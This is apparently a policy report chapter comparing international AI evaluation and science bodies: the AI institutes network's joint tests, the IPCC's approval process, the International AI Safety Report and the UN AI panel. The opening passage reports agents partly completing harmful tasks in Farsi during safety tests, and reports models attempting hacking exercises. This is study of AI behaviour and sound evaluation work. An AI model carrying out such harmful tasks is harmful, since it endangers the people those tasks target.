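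These pass rates reflect more than danger, because an agent also failed if it refused or bungled a harmless task. Agents bungled about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Canada's markers found that agents working in Farsi often finished only part of a harmful task because they could not use the translated tools. The markers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. French markers thought a single pass rate across such different tasks was extremely hard to interpret. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

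In the cybersecurity tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings between runs. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Raising the randomness of the output hurt one model's performance but not the other's, though the summary of findings mixes up the two models. The testers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one exercise named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

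The main lessons were that institutes should agree beforehand which ambiguous tasks count as harmful, make simulated tools behave like real ones, and check that every task can be solved. These results are modest for a test of this scale, but the participants had said that method mattered more to them than scores.

### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses published records to identify what each member did in all three joint tests.

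| Recorded part in the three tests | Members |
|---|---|
| Led all or part of every test, and ran models each time | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Led all or part of one test and ran models in it, with a smaller part in another | Japan, United States |
| Never led, but ran models in two tests | Australia |
| Never led, but ran models in one test | EU AI Office, France, South Korea |
| Took part in two tests, with no recorded model runs | Canada, Kenya |

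The institutes that led the tests also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya was well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the judges.

Adan and colleagues note limits in the records. Reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and the first report named only its leaders. Kenya has no recorded model runs, but neither does Canada, a rich country, and both may have chosen to specialise. Even so, formally equal members depend on whoever owns the testing platform, and the published records give Kenya no right to rerun the tests or reuse the material.

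### The July 2026 guidance

The members completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul. It advises third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models, on tests that software marks automatically. It recommends that they decide what to measure before choosing a test, and check a sample of the automated marking against human judgement. It also recommends that they keep full logs and record their settings, the kind of information the three institutes needed to explain their different maths scores. Evaluators are also advised to hold back some questions, typically 20% to 30%, for the final run and not look at them while adjusting their instructions to the model.

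The guidance only makes recommendations to evaluators. No institute promises to follow them in its own tests, to share results or to give other members access to models. The guidance also leaves out much of what matters most for safety, including tests of agents, tests of safeguards against misuse, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. The members say they may cover these areas in later publications.

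UK AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the next round will pay particular attention to agents. Three institutes have published answers to some of the open questions from February. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about which details evaluators should disclose, and France about what to prioritise when money and time are short.

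### The advantages and costs of a loose design

Speed is the network's clearest advantage. The institutes had finished their first joint test by the launch meeting. They published the second less than three months later and the third five months after that. They did not need to ratify a treaty or agree on a budget first.

They also shared working methods and learned from one test to the next. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second test, in which France contributed an internal cybersecurity benchmark that the UK then ran. The institutes agreed on their instructions to the model before the cybersecurity tests, and so avoided a repeat of the first test's confusion. For the third test they added a second judge and kept the judges' verdicts off the human markers' main sheets.

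Nobody can require a member to take part. The United States helped lead the first test, had only a small recorded role in the second and was absent from the third, although the other institutes used its code in the cybersecurity work. US officials did attend the July 2025 directors' meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The network published the results of the third test to accompany that meeting.

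The network cannot obtain access to models. The models named in its published tests are all open, so an institute can run them without the developer's help. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the American and British institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, separately from the network's joint test. Joining the network does not entitle other members to such arrangements with developers.

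Follow-up is also voluntary. Adan and colleagues looked for a joint test published after July 2025 and had found none by October 2026. The consensus statement and the guidance show that the members kept working, but neither contains new test results. Fifteen months is a long gap for a body with "measurement" in its name, especially when AI agents have improved so much in that time.

Policy changes at home also affect the members. In the week after the launch, Hersey asked whether uncertainty in Washington and London would hamper the network. By July 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". A few months later, the network dropped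 "safety" from its own name at a meeting that CAISI hosted.

The British government's announcement does not mention the American change, and no published document shows that Washington asked for the new name. Still, the order of events suggests that the network followed its two most powerful members. NIST's account of the February consensus, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it intends to keep advocating for American interests. CAISI also says that the consensus reflects much of its own work, and the July guidance does build mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

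The network's loose design probably also helped to keep the United States in. The network had no treaty to renounce and could change its name by agreement, so an administration that was removing "safety" from its own institutions could stay. A body with a fixed safety mandate and compulsory duties might have lost the American institute, though it might still have tested agents jointly without the Americans, as the other nine members did in July 2025.

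## How governments and scientists share control of the IPCC

Canada and France modelled their planned AI panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and planners of later scientific panels on AI have also looked to it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to review published studies, and it does no research of its own. It is a blended body because it joins a plenary of governments to a large network of volunteer scientists, and it has operated far longer than any AI body.

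### Governments, bureau, staff and authors

The plenary consists of 195 member governments, meets twice a year and decides by consensus. For each assessment cycle it elects a bureau of about 40 experts to lead the scientific work. Three working groups divide the subject into physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to reduce emissions). Two members of the bureau chair each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

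The IPCC secretariat has only 15 staff, according to Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*. They work at the WMO's headquarters in Geneva and do not directly help produce the reports. Each working group has its own support unit of five to ten people to help its scientists. The original GPAI also had separate staff for governments and experts, but the IPCC's units support co-chairs elected by all the member governments.

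Scientists write the reports without pay. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, 2024) counts 723 experts who contributed to the sixth assessment, completed in 2023. The bureau has little power over these volunteers. One scientist who coordinated a chapter told the researchers that some colleagues "did zero work" and that outside contributors had done more than some of the official authors.

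### One report from outline to approval

The sixth assessment's report on mitigation, which governments approved in April 2022, shows how the work passes back and forth between the two sides.

Under the IPCC's procedures, a scoping meeting of experts drafts the outline of each report (IPCC, 2013). Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate the participants. The plenary of member governments then decides whether to commission the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget, so governments settle what the report will cover before anyone chooses the authors. Hannah Hughes, who has studied the IPCC for 15 years, argues in Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024) that people often overlook how involved governments are throughout the process.

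Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but the working group's bureau selects them and can add others. The bureau has to balance expertise, region, gender and previous IPCC experience. The mitigation report had 228 experts.

Experts review the first full draft of an IPCC report, and governments and experts review the second. The procedures normally allow eight weeks for each review. Once governments accept the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

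Meanwhile, a team of about fifty people condensed the findings into a Summary for Policymakers, the only part that most people read. Governments commented on this too. O'Reilly and colleagues found that writing teams commonly censor themselves at this stage by dropping passages that drew hostile comments. The mitigation team cut a figure on the feasibility of different ways to reduce emissions, partly because governments had attacked it.

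In an approval session, staff project the summary on a screen and delegates go through it line by line. Sentences under discussion are highlighted in yellow, approved ones in green, and those put aside for later in purple. A delegation can speak as often as it likes, and a sentence passes only if everyone agrees. The session due to end on 1 April 2022 finished more than 40 hours late, and the summary had grown by a third, largely through added qualifications and footnotes.

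Governments "accept" the full report as a whole, which means they regard it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having agreed each line. The authors remain responsible for it. Even in the summary, any change has to be true to the authors' understanding of the science, and delegates can't add information that the report has not assessed. In principle, governments can keep an accurate sentence out of the summary but can't insert one that the authors reject.

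### How approval changes the text

O'Reilly and colleagues followed the sixth assessment for five years. They attended twelve meetings of authors, conducted more than 200 interviews and watched the working groups' approval sessions online. They had no official access to the groups that wrote the chapters and summaries, though some groups let them in.

IPCC authors said that government approval can make a summary more readable and relevant. Only about forty governments took an active part, and the biggest disputes were over wording that could affect a country's position in the UN climate negotiations.

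One such dispute, in February 2022, concerned "overshoot", when warming passes 1.5°C and later falls back. China argued that there was too little data on its effects and wanted the 1.5°C threshold removed from several sentences. Small island states and richer countries refused. After four days of talks in a smaller group, China was alone in its position. The chairs could have recorded its dissent in a footnote, which the procedures allow, but participants dread this because it shows that consensus has failed. The final text instead included a caveat about limited modelling, a footnote explaining the authors' confidence, and the wording "e.g., above 1.5°C". The section's headline statement still included a warning of severe additional risks above 1.5°C.

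A few weeks later, a dispute between governments led to the removal of a whole figure from the mitigation summary. The figure compared investment in cutting emissions with the investment needed, and grouped countries as "developed" or "developing". The United States objected to the grouping and China insisted on keeping it. The authors tried to save the figure by removing the labels, but China vetoed the change and a co-chair withdrew the figure. It remained in the report's longer technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

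Such cuts have happened before and since. In 2014, delegates removed material on countries' incomes and emissions from another mitigation summary when they could not agree and time was short, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that in 2023 Saudi Arabia blocked Finland's attempt to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change.

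Stamina also matters. Several authors thought that a few delegations deliberately slowed the sessions until everyone else was tired enough to give in. "At 4 am you just say yes," one said. The 2023 session on the final synthesis report ran 49 hours over schedule, and many delegates from developing countries had left before it ended.

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) give a more favourable account in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They measured how readable the summaries were and followed one of them through all its revisions. Most of the revisions linked to government review came before the approval session, when authors were mainly improving clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the session had more to do with policy relevance, fuller lists of examples and nuances in expert judgement. Some summaries became easier to read,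 but not all.

One of the four researchers, Christopher Field, had been a member of the IPCC's bureau, so this was partly an insider's assessment. The two studies are still compatible, because most edits may be harmless while a few late deletions remove what matters most to the negotiations. Revisions made before the session may also include the self-censorship that O'Reilly and colleagues describe. If so, governments influence more of the text than is visible at the session.

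### Does consent lead governments to use the findings?

The main argument for approval is that governments will find it hard to dismiss conclusions they have agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments "have full ownership" of the latest report. Kari De Pryck, a co-author of *Inside the IPCC*, quotes him in her chapter *Governmental Approval* and argues that governments may sometimes make the reports less relevant to policy.

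There is some evidence that governments and courts use the IPCC's reports. The first assessment, in 1990, was the scientific basis for negotiating the UN's 1992 climate treaty. According to a Reuters article, *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), later findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal, and international courts have cited the reports. O'Reilly and colleagues say few countries at the UN talks now openly question whether climate change is real.

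They also found that governments can pick the findings they like and ignore the rest. Because each government wants something in the summary, governments can quote the same document to support urgent action or continued use of fossil fuels. A government can also leave the IPCC after approving its reports. The United States took part in approving the sixth assessment and left in January 2026.

None of this separates the effect of government approval from the effect of the scientists' reputations or of the treaty negotiations that the reports feed into. Hughes and colleagues recommend that those who must act on a panel's findings should help to produce them. They base this on years of research on the IPCC and on interviews and roundtables with 14 of the 28 people they invited. Their recommendation is informed, but it rests largely on the judgement of people close to the IPCC. Measuring the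 effect of approval would require comparing approved findings with similar ones that governments had not approved.

### The 2010 review

The fourth assessment, published in 2007, contained errors that damaged the IPCC's credibility. The best known was a claim in the impacts report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Around the time the errors came to light, hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and opponents of climate policy used them to attack the field. In a statement reported by IISD, the IPCC defended its procedures and said that no assessment of this kind could be completely free of errors.

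It also asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures. The Council reported on 31 August 2010, according to a briefing by Hicks and Ward, and governments changed the procedures over the next two years. Their decisions at a meeting in Kampala, listed in IPCC (2011), covered the review process, the choice of workshop participants and the approval sessions. The IPCC now has a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for handling possible errors.

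The reforms kept line-by-line approval, which could not have prevented the glacier error because delegates do not examine the chapters that closely. Catching it was the job of the authors and reviewers. The episode does suggest that the IPCC can repair its procedures after a public embarrassment, though it has found this harder without one. The IPCC is supposed to review its principles and procedures at least every five years, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that in March 2026 governments postponed the latest review to future sessions. They also failed to approve the minutes of their last three sessions, partly because they disagreed about naming the countries that had spoken.

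### Slow cycles and unequal participation

The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, five to nine years apart. It publishes special reports on narrower subjects between some of them. In January 2024 governments considered replacing the large assessment with a series of these shorter reports, but chose to keep it, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2024). A panel on AI that worked at this pace would often describe systems no longer in use.

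The long process also favours people with the money and time to take part. Governments pay for most authors' travel, and a trust fund covers some costs for authors from developing countries. Some authors in the United States and Europe get time off from teaching, but many elsewhere do the work on top of a full job, often in their second or third language. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that developing countries speak up so much during approval because they have less influence over the chapters.

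The bureau has tried to correct the imbalance. Just over half of the lead authors and editors for the seventh assessment come from developing countries or economies in transition. O'Reilly and colleagues warn, however, that members of a writing team can still have little effect on the text. Money limits governments' participation too. In October 2026 delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat thought this could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter. Delegates did not adopt the proposal, according to UA.News' *Науковці IPCC продовжать роботу над звітами попри глухий кут*, which summarises a Climate Home News report.

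### The dispute over the next reports

Governments have failed to agree a timetable for the seventh assessment at six sessions in a row since January 2024. Robert Vautard, a working group co-chair, told Reuters that agreeing one used to take "a matter of minutes". Governments disagree about whether all three working group reports should appear before a UN climate summit in late 2028, where countries will take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement.

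The co-chairs proposed finishing the reports in May, July and September 2028. European countries, small island states and the least developed countries, among others, want them before the summit so the findings can inform its decisions. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others want the second and third reports in 2029. They say a rushed schedule would strain reviewers and leave out scientists in poorer countries, who need longer to publish their research.

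Critics suspect the oil producers in this group of stalling. That explanation fits Saudi Arabia better than Kenya, which also wants more time and whose IPCC representative is a climate scientist. But the least developed countries, which have the most to gain from wider participation, have called the delay a betrayal. The stocktake's dates also weaken the timing argument. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, the technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the co-chairs' schedule would deliver only the first report in time.

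The deadlock also held up the budget. The trust fund was already spending more than it received, and the United States had been its largest contributor. The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa ended with no budget or timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the result as a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online and agreed a 2027 budget on 4 December, but postponed the timetable decision until a session in Singapore in March. The chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

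The IPCC announced that work on all planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called this "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on only under very difficult conditions. After the Addis Ababa session, nearly 120 of the 664 authors had signed an open letter promising to keep working.

### The five questions, and the missing comparison

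| Question | The IPCC |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Governments agree the outline, schedule, budget and summary; the bureau selects authors, who write the chapters |
| Can a member be bound against its will? | No; governments decide by consensus, and the reports oblige nobody to act |
| Who directs the staff? | The secretariat serves the plenary from the WMO's offices; support units work with the co-chairs |
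| Who pays? | Governments, mostly through voluntary contributions; authors give their time for free |
| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | Nobody has a vote in the plenary; more than 280 observer organisations may attend and can nominate authors |

The body most similar to the IPCC is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012 and modelled partly on it. Like the IPCC, IPBES has a plenary of governments that approves summaries line by line, but it also has a standing expert panel, elected from the UN's five regions, to oversee its scientific work. Because the two designs are similar, comparing them reveals little about how a network without governments in charge would perform.

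No purely networked climate panel has the same standing as the IPCC. Before the IPCC was founded in 1988, scientists published climate assessments through various agencies and workshops, but they had no established forum where governments met to consider the results. The climate treaty followed in 1992. This timing fits the claim that involving governments made the science more influential, but governments were already becoming concerned about the climate, and that concern may have produced both the panel and the treaty.

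The IPCC shows that a blended body can keep hundreds of volunteers and nearly all the world's governments working on the same reports for decades, even when the governments' interests conflict. But the IPCC is vulnerable to delay because governments alone control its timetable and budget. A minority of them has held up both, while the authors have carried on drafting the chapters.

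## Two scientific panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two groups of scientists, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now review AI research for governments, roughly as the IPCC reviews climate research. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Both groups summarise published studies, and their rules bar them from recommending policies. Unlike the IPCC, they can publish without governments' approval. They differ in who set them up, who sits on them and who settles disagreements about wording.

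### A report with one chair

As host of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead a review of what researchers know about the most capable AI systems. When the first full edition came out, the UK government (2025) had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they chose a suitable long-term international home. Almost two years later, the secretariat is still in the UK AI Security Institute, which also coordinates the network of national institutes.

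As chair, Bengio has more formal power over the text than anyone has over an IPCC report. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair oversees the report from beginning to end and has the final say over its content. More than 100 experts contribute.

Governments take part as advisers. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists places for 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The nominees include Canada's chief science adviser, an academic for China, a Commerce Department lawyer for the United States and a senior Sony executive for Japan. Australia and the Philippines had not yet filled their places. The advisers comment on the content and agree to promote the findings at home, but they cannot veto any of the text.

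The British institute is close to being a lead organisation here too. The arrangement is a blended body with a strong centre, because one person controls the text and one government provides the staff.

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, about six months after the summit. The rules called for a fuller version in the last quarter of that year, but it came out on 29 January 2025. The team then published two short updates before the second full edition came out in February 2026. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management.

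### Forty experts and no plenary

The UN panel took far longer to set up. Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary advisory body in 2023, which proposed the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments agreed to it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, then took eleven months to settle the details, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

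The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for a panel of 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year and can add thematic briefs on subjects they choose. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and form their own working groups. The co-chairs brief the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year, but the Assembly has no power to approve or amend what the panel writes. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

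More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel through an open call in autumn 2025. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: its telecommunications agency (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He then proposed 40 members, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

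The United States objected anyway. The Inquirer reported that its delegate, Lovelace, refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The complaint about transparency has some basis. The UN published its criteria, but the Assembly received exactly as many names as there were seats, so it could not choose between candidates.

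The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel had to finish a report by July. On 19 June the co-chairs explained to the Assembly how they had approached the work. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatic record of that session.

The members divided themselves into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to the economy and child safety. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from all the groups formed a small editorial team for urgent decisions. The whole panel also met online every week.

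In Madrid, the panel's members also discussed what to do if one member's objection to a conclusion threatened to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off on it or refuse. A refusal would be recorded at the end of the report but would not stop publication, and in the end nobody refused. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, describes its text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

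According to the web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act on a danger by the time governments have good evidence of it. They write at length about the gap between countries, citing estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A translation system working in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in text telling patients what they had received intravenously.

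They also list questions they could not answer, such as whether the time AI saves on single tasks will lead to faster growth across whole economies. The first full annual report is due by May 2027.

### Staff, money and the Global Dialogue

Governments created the panel without giving it a budget, and the resolution required Guterres to find staff for it "within existing resources and mandates". Sherwin Bryce-Pease, a South African broadcaster, pointed out to Guterres that the UN was talking of running out of money in July, the month of the panel's first big event, and asked how it could support a new body. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres answered that there would be many ways to find funding for something of global interest.

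The funding came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. Bengio told the Assembly in June that more in-person meetings would be vital and asked governments to keep paying for them.

The preliminary report lists 21 staff from seven UN bodies, coordinated by Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Nine officials served as rapporteurs, including people from UNESCO, the UN human rights office and the Department of Peace Operations. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to their university on administrative matters.

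Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy. The panel must present its annual report there, so governments debate the science only after the report is published.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegates had five days to read the panel's report before the meeting. According to the ITU, they discussed its findings in four thematic groups. The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first two as AI's promise for development and the persistent divides in computing power, data and skills, points that few governments would dispute. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society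 groups, explains that the Dialogue produces nothing binding and that governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which reduces the summary's political weight.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because they must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (November 2026) reports that the panel has begun to issue thematic briefs and that the first co-chairs found governments still divided over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

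At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments cannot change the scientists' text, but this gives them some influence over the scientists, because they could end the panel's mandate more than a year before the members' terms run out.

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chair, with advice from people whom governments nominate | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
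| Can a member be bound against its will? | No country takes on obligations; the chair can overrule advisers and writers | No country takes on obligations; no panel member can veto the text |
| Who directs the staff? | The UK institute hosts the secretariat; the chair oversees the writing | The UN's digital office coordinates; editors answer to the panel on content |
| Who pays? | The UK provides the secretariat | Existing UN budgets and voluntary gifts |
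| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | Nobody; experts write at the chair's invitation | Only individual experts sit on the panel; companies and civil society can join the Dialogue |

### Should governments have a hand in it?

According to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a loose link between governments and the scientists on the UN panel, through which governments could offer guidance on administration and governance. They also wanted more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke spoke for a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, so his account of the richer countries' position is an opponent's. The resolution is consistent with his account, since developing countries got a requirement that Guterres give "due consideration" to governments' nominations,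 and the sessions with the Assembly, but no standing channel for guidance.

The argument for a link is that a politically distant panel has less influence. Oweke argues that governments listen to institutions that respond to their priorities and understand their circumstances, and that complete isolation from governments can make a scientific finding irrelevant to policy. Ressa told the Assembly that the matter was more than procedural for poorer countries, which know what it is like to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect.

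The reply is that government approval makes reports slower and less candid, as the IPCC's long cycles and deleted figures suggest. An annual report on AI would not be workable under that process. When several delegations asked for recommendations, Bengio similarly said that making any would quickly politicise the panel and make it difficult for it to stick to the evidence.

Much of this reply addresses something the developing countries had not asked for, at least on Oweke's account. Governments can help choose a panel's questions without approving its answers. A government that wants research on crop forecasting or its own languages needs a say in the questions and gains little from approving the answers. The IPCC's worst delays in approving text come from government approval of its answers, although the dispute over its timetable shows that control over the programme of work can also cause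 deadlock. A loose link that gave governments no control over the schedule would have carried less risk than the comparison with the IPCC suggests.

The American objection, on the other hand, is an argument for keeping governments out. The United States said it feared the influence of authoritarian regimes on the panel, even though panel members take no instructions from any government. It would hardly have been less worried about a council on which those regimes had votes.

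A panel can also be cautious without government involvement. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center". She said delegates should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Safety Report's writers face somewhat less pull towards the middle because a single chair, Bengio, has the final say, though he has to keep his advisers and contributors willing to take part.

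The June session also showed that governments disagree about what they want from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China hoped for practical ones. India endorsed Uruguay's statement but asked the panel to avoid policy prescription. India also warned that AI's risks "should not become the sole focus" of the panel's work, and Russia asked for a politically neutral text. No American delegate spoke. Governments with no power over the wording can still put public pressure on the writers, and the members did present their work as a "balanced" account of risks and opportunities. It would be hard to tell how much of that balance came from outside pressure and how much from the panel's membership, since Ressa said many members wanted to look for the opportunities.

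### The Oxford proposal

Four months before the resolution, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a design between the IPCC's and a panel made up only of scientists. Their paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, was written for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative in response to the UN's first draft, from March 2025. That draft had an expert committee of 20 and an advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. The paper proposed replacing the advisory committee with a council of 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms.

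An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to governments or companies would sit below the council and write the annual report. Four working groups of outside specialists, covering capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and development, would send it material every six months. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council. The UK AI Security Institute would become vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, so that the UN could merge the Safety Report into its own report if governments wished.

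The council would approve the choice of experts and the final report. Its power to change the text would be limited:

- The experts' wording would be the default.
- Two-thirds of the council, or 27 governments out of 40, would have to vote for any change.
- A single government that disagreed could add a footnote of dissent, but could not remove anything.
- The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus, and would otherwise need a two-thirds vote.

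Morse and colleagues took their models from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a board of 35 governments, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council has 36. They argued that governments that helped approve a report would publicise and use it, and that a two-thirds rule would prevent holdouts from delaying the yearly schedule, as they can under consensus.

The rule deals well with the IPCC's problem of one or two delegations wearing down the rest in overnight sessions. But if 27 votes are needed to approve the report, 14 governments could withhold approval, and the proposal leaves unclear whether the experts' text would still be published.

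Oweke negotiated for 134 countries, which make up 69% of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, they would have about 28 seats, one more than they would need to rewrite a passage without any rich country's vote. These countries seldom act together, as India showed in June, but governments that opposed any channel for political influence were unlikely to accept that risk.

In August 2025 the Assembly created a single panel of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. The draft text published by the United Nations (2025) already had this design by June. Governments did not adopt the Oxford council or the two committees of the first draft.

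### Company employees, donors and UN officials

Governments agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, which fund much AI research. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke, whose count excludes companies from other countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page also lists governments and international organisations among the members' backgrounds.

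The panel manages these ties mostly through disclosure and promises. Candidates must declare their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep their declarations up to date. As UN "experts on mission", members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel strictly limited who could attend its meetings and see its documents.

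Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, think this falls short. The preliminary report names the donors but not the amounts or any conditions, and it includes no declarations of interests from individual members. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel publish every member's interests, set up a committee that can require members to step aside from a subject, and pool donations so that no government funds a particular piece of work.

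They point out that the members criticise AI developers for testing their own systems, yet rely heavily on developers' evidence for claims about what AI can do. They also find that the emphasis on the most advanced systems and catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not accuse anyone of being captured. They add that the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics. That complaint is fair, and publishing the method would answer it. Britain asked in June whether the panel would do so, and the co-chairs did not say.

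Some of the critique is weaker. Tucker and colleagues call it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's text, but the resolution gives them no such power, and the UN's own guidance rules out any UN review or approval of the findings. They are also right that the report shows little disagreement, although members had a way to record dissent and chose not to use it. (Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. The article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, and both facts appear at the end of the article.)

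In a submission in early 2025, the non-profit law centre ECNL had already asked for more openness about disagreement (ECNL, 2025). It preferred the British-hosted report's commitment to state where experts agree and set out the debate where they don't, and thought this would avoid some of the IPCC's difficulties.

A panel that barred all company employees would lose knowledge that outsiders to the building of advanced systems don't have. The Oxford proposal kept company employees off the main committee but allowed up to three in each working group of 15 to 20, where they would have contributed knowledge without voting on the annual report. The UN panel has no such division, so its members from companies approve the text like everyone else.

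UN officials are another interested party. Oweke reports that UN agencies compete for mandates on AI as donations shrink, and that governments therefore wanted them to handle only logistics. Governments also did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, and the resolution spreads the work across the UN system, though in practice that office coordinates the staff.

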